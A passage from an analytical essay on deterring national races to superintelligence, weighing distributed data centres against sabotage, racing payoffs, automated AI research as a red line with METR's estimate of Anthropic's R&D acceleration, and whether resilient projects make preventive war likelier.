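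Some forms of sabotage become easier. A spy needs to get into only one site that holds a copy of the model, whereas a bomber has to destroy every site. If each of 20 sites has an independent 5% chance of being penetrated, a spy has about a 64% chance of getting into at least one. A comment under Wildeford and Delaney's essay treats stealing a model as a kind of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two countries. A saboteur at one site could also send bad corrections to the shared model, though the developer could restore an earlier saved version after noticing the problem.

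Spreading out a project therefore protects it best against missiles and less well against spies, who are also the attackers least likely to start a war.

### Whether the threat outweighs the prize

Even a credible threat of attack may not deter a state that badly wants superintelligence. In a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) point out that a state that stops its own AI programme loses about as much as it would if a rival destroyed the programme. So it may as well keep going and hope that the attack never comes or doesn't work.

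*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes supporters of an AI race as seeing the choice facing two countries as a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each country gets 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

Now suppose the other country sabotages a lone racer and stops it with probability p. A racer that is stopped gets 2 points, one fewer than if both had held back, because it has wasted its investment. Racing earns 4(1 − p) + 2p on average, which is less than 3 only if p is above 50%. Racing is therefore not worthwhile with the single site, where p is 90% and it earns 2.2 points, but it is worthwhile with the 20 sites, where p is 12% and it earns about 3.8.

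These numbers are only illustrative, and the 12% figure makes racing look better than it is because it leaves out the harm to the racer of losing nine-tenths of its computing power. The game can also represent the objection from Rehman and colleagues. If a racer that is stopped ends up no worse off than one that held back, it gets 3 points instead of 2. Racing then never earns less than holding back, and no chance of sabotage below 100% is enough to deter it.

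Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats of sabotage can be useful even against a state that is determined to race. The state would have to spend money on protecting its data centres, leaving less for research. It might also choose a slower method if rivals made clear that they would attack fully automated research. And if it refused all inspections and kept racing despite minor sabotage, other countries would learn how dangerous its intentions were.

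The point about protection is weaker for a distributed project. Companies already have their own reasons to want several sites and training methods that survive broken chips, and these would provide much of the protection at no extra cost. Rivals would also learn very little from seeing it, since they couldn't tell whether a company had built in ten states to find electricity or to survive an attack.

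Rehman and colleagues also call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja quote this phrase and reject it, arguing that a state that seeks total dominance is the aggressor and one that sabotages it is defending itself. Their argument is strongest when the state really is seeking dominance, and much weaker when a private company is doing research that may or may not lead to it.

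### Automated research as a red line

Hendrycks has suggested automated AI research as a red line. In a post that MIRI quotes, he gives the example of thousands of AIs doing research without people. He says that this would probably take months to produce superintelligence and that rivals could detect and disrupt it. Some critics think the process could take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections run from months to years.

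MIRI raises a problem that doesn't depend on speed. A state can approach the line in steps so small that none seems to justify an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing. AI companies may be doing this without meaning to, because each new model takes over a little more of their researchers' work.

Recent evidence from Anthropic supports this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tries to measure how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent more than 11 weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and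 October 2025.

METR's main estimate, 1.9 times the earlier pace, is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gave 1.4. METR thought that AI might account for about 80% of the current speed-up, though AI had probably mattered less in late 2025. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

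Anthropic has its own threshold for this kind of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways the company can meet it. It can build a model that could replace all of its research staff at a competitive cost, or it can observe or expect two years' worth of normal progress in a single year, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the gain. In a financial filing on November 10, 2026, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold because of "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not because of what it had seen in current models.

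Neither METR's estimate nor Anthropic's statement means that AIs now do research without people. Anthropic doesn't think its newest model is close to replacing its researchers. Yang (2026), writing for the Chinese technology site DoNews, reports that Anthropic also has no plans to let its AI design and build new leading models without substantial human supervision. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Anthropic hasn't crossed the red line, judging by Hendrycks's example.

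A rival government would have had great difficulty telling how close Anthropic was to any line it had drawn. If that line was a doubling of the pace of R&D, even METR's main estimate would have left the government unsure whether the company had crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had already passed its own threshold in July. According to Zinner, Anthropic's private figures implied a speed-up of 1.97, almost exactly the doubling in its policy, yet most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not passed the threshold. A spy who stole the complete report would have found the same disagreement.

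The company warned in its first filing, on October 26, that it might itself identify a significant acceleration only afterwards. A week later, it added that this had already happened. Progress is also becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

Private companies complicate deterrence in other ways. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's core business plan as using AI to build better AI, and reports that the company expects to lose to its competitors if the plan fails. Under MAIM, this plan counts as a bid for world domination, but for the company it is a way to stay in business. The threshold is also part of a policy that Anthropic (2026) calls voluntary. A foreign threat would have to persuade the American government to restrain its companies, which might be difficult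 if officials believed the companies were protecting the country's lead.

Companies' public disclosures help rival states a little. Anybody can read a financial filing, so foreign governments learned about Anthropic's decision without spying. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers, and this secrecy also keeps foreign governments from judging whether to worry.

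Distribution makes this red line even harder to monitor. Copies of a model doing research can be spread across several buildings, and from outside they look like copies answering customers' questions.

Hendrycks and Khoja think deterrence can work without a precise line. For example, American generals have hinted that they might answer a devastating cyberattack on essential services with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how bad the attack would have to be. The example is only partly convincing, because everybody would notice if hackers shut down the power grid and would know roughly when it happened, while research that speeds up by a few percent each month involves no such obvious event.

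MIRI would draw the line much earlier, for example at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres. These activities are easier to see, and a limit on a country's total computing power would apply no matter how many buildings held the chips. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves note that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. But countries would have to give up some of the benefits of advanced AI well before anyone had shown it to be dangerous, and chips that companies already own would keep working.

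### Whether projects that survive make war less likely

Distributing AI systems might calm a crisis, much as hiding missiles on submarines reduced the pressure to fire first during the Cold War. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) draws on this history and proposes making American AI more resilient to deter conflict. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also recommends resilience, along with mutual restraint and assurances, as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

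Resilience could weaken the spiral that Arnold fears, in which each side attacks because it expects the other to attack. A country might think there is a 50% chance that its rival will strike. If it has one data centre and the strike works 90% of the time, it has a 45% chance of losing everything if it waits. With 20 sites, that chance falls to about 6%. Leaders who face the smaller risk can wait a week to find out whether the warning of an attack was a mistake.

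But submarines that survive an attack preserve a country's ability to retaliate, which keeps both sides in a stalemate, while data centres that survive let the country keep working towards superintelligence, which could end the stalemate. A closer comparison may be with missile defences, which also protect a country from its rival. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit those in 1972 because each feared that the other might attack if it were protected from retaliation.

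Distribution might work like the submarines if the two countries were nearly level and neither expected a sudden breakthrough, because each could then lose some data centres without falling permanently behind. It would work more like a shield if one country were far ahead and about to automate its research. The other country would know that an attack could only delay its rival, and that it might soon lose the chance to attack at all.

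If that country couldn't destroy the data centres, it might turn to punishment, threatening power stations, ports or military bases. MIRI thinks MAIM would probably have to rely on such threats anyway, because the prize is so large and denial so uncertain, and warns that they are more likely to get out of control. Hendrycks and Khoja add that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if they lost hope of disrupting their rivals or stealing their models. A country may therefore be in more danger if nobody can stop its AI project by sabotage.

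Much may depend on what else a country does when it spreads out its hardware, such as whether it admits foreign inspectors. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list preventive war as one of the separate ways a race could cause a catastrophe, and note that it becomes more likely when a country can't credibly promise not to dominate the others. Twenty data centres would be hard to destroy either way, but inspections would make the country easier to trust. Without them, rivals would have more reason for fear and fewer ways to act on it short of war.

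A comment under Wildeford and Delaney's essay suggests that countries agree to keep their chips in a few exposed places so that each could still sabotage the other. The 1972 limits on missile defence are a precedent for choosing to stay vulnerable. But companies would have to give up sites they want for ordinary reasons, such as cheaper power, and each government would need to be confident that the other had no large undeclared data centres. The agreement would also leave both countries with fewer and more tempting targets, so it would be safest between rivals who already had some reason to believe neither was about to win.
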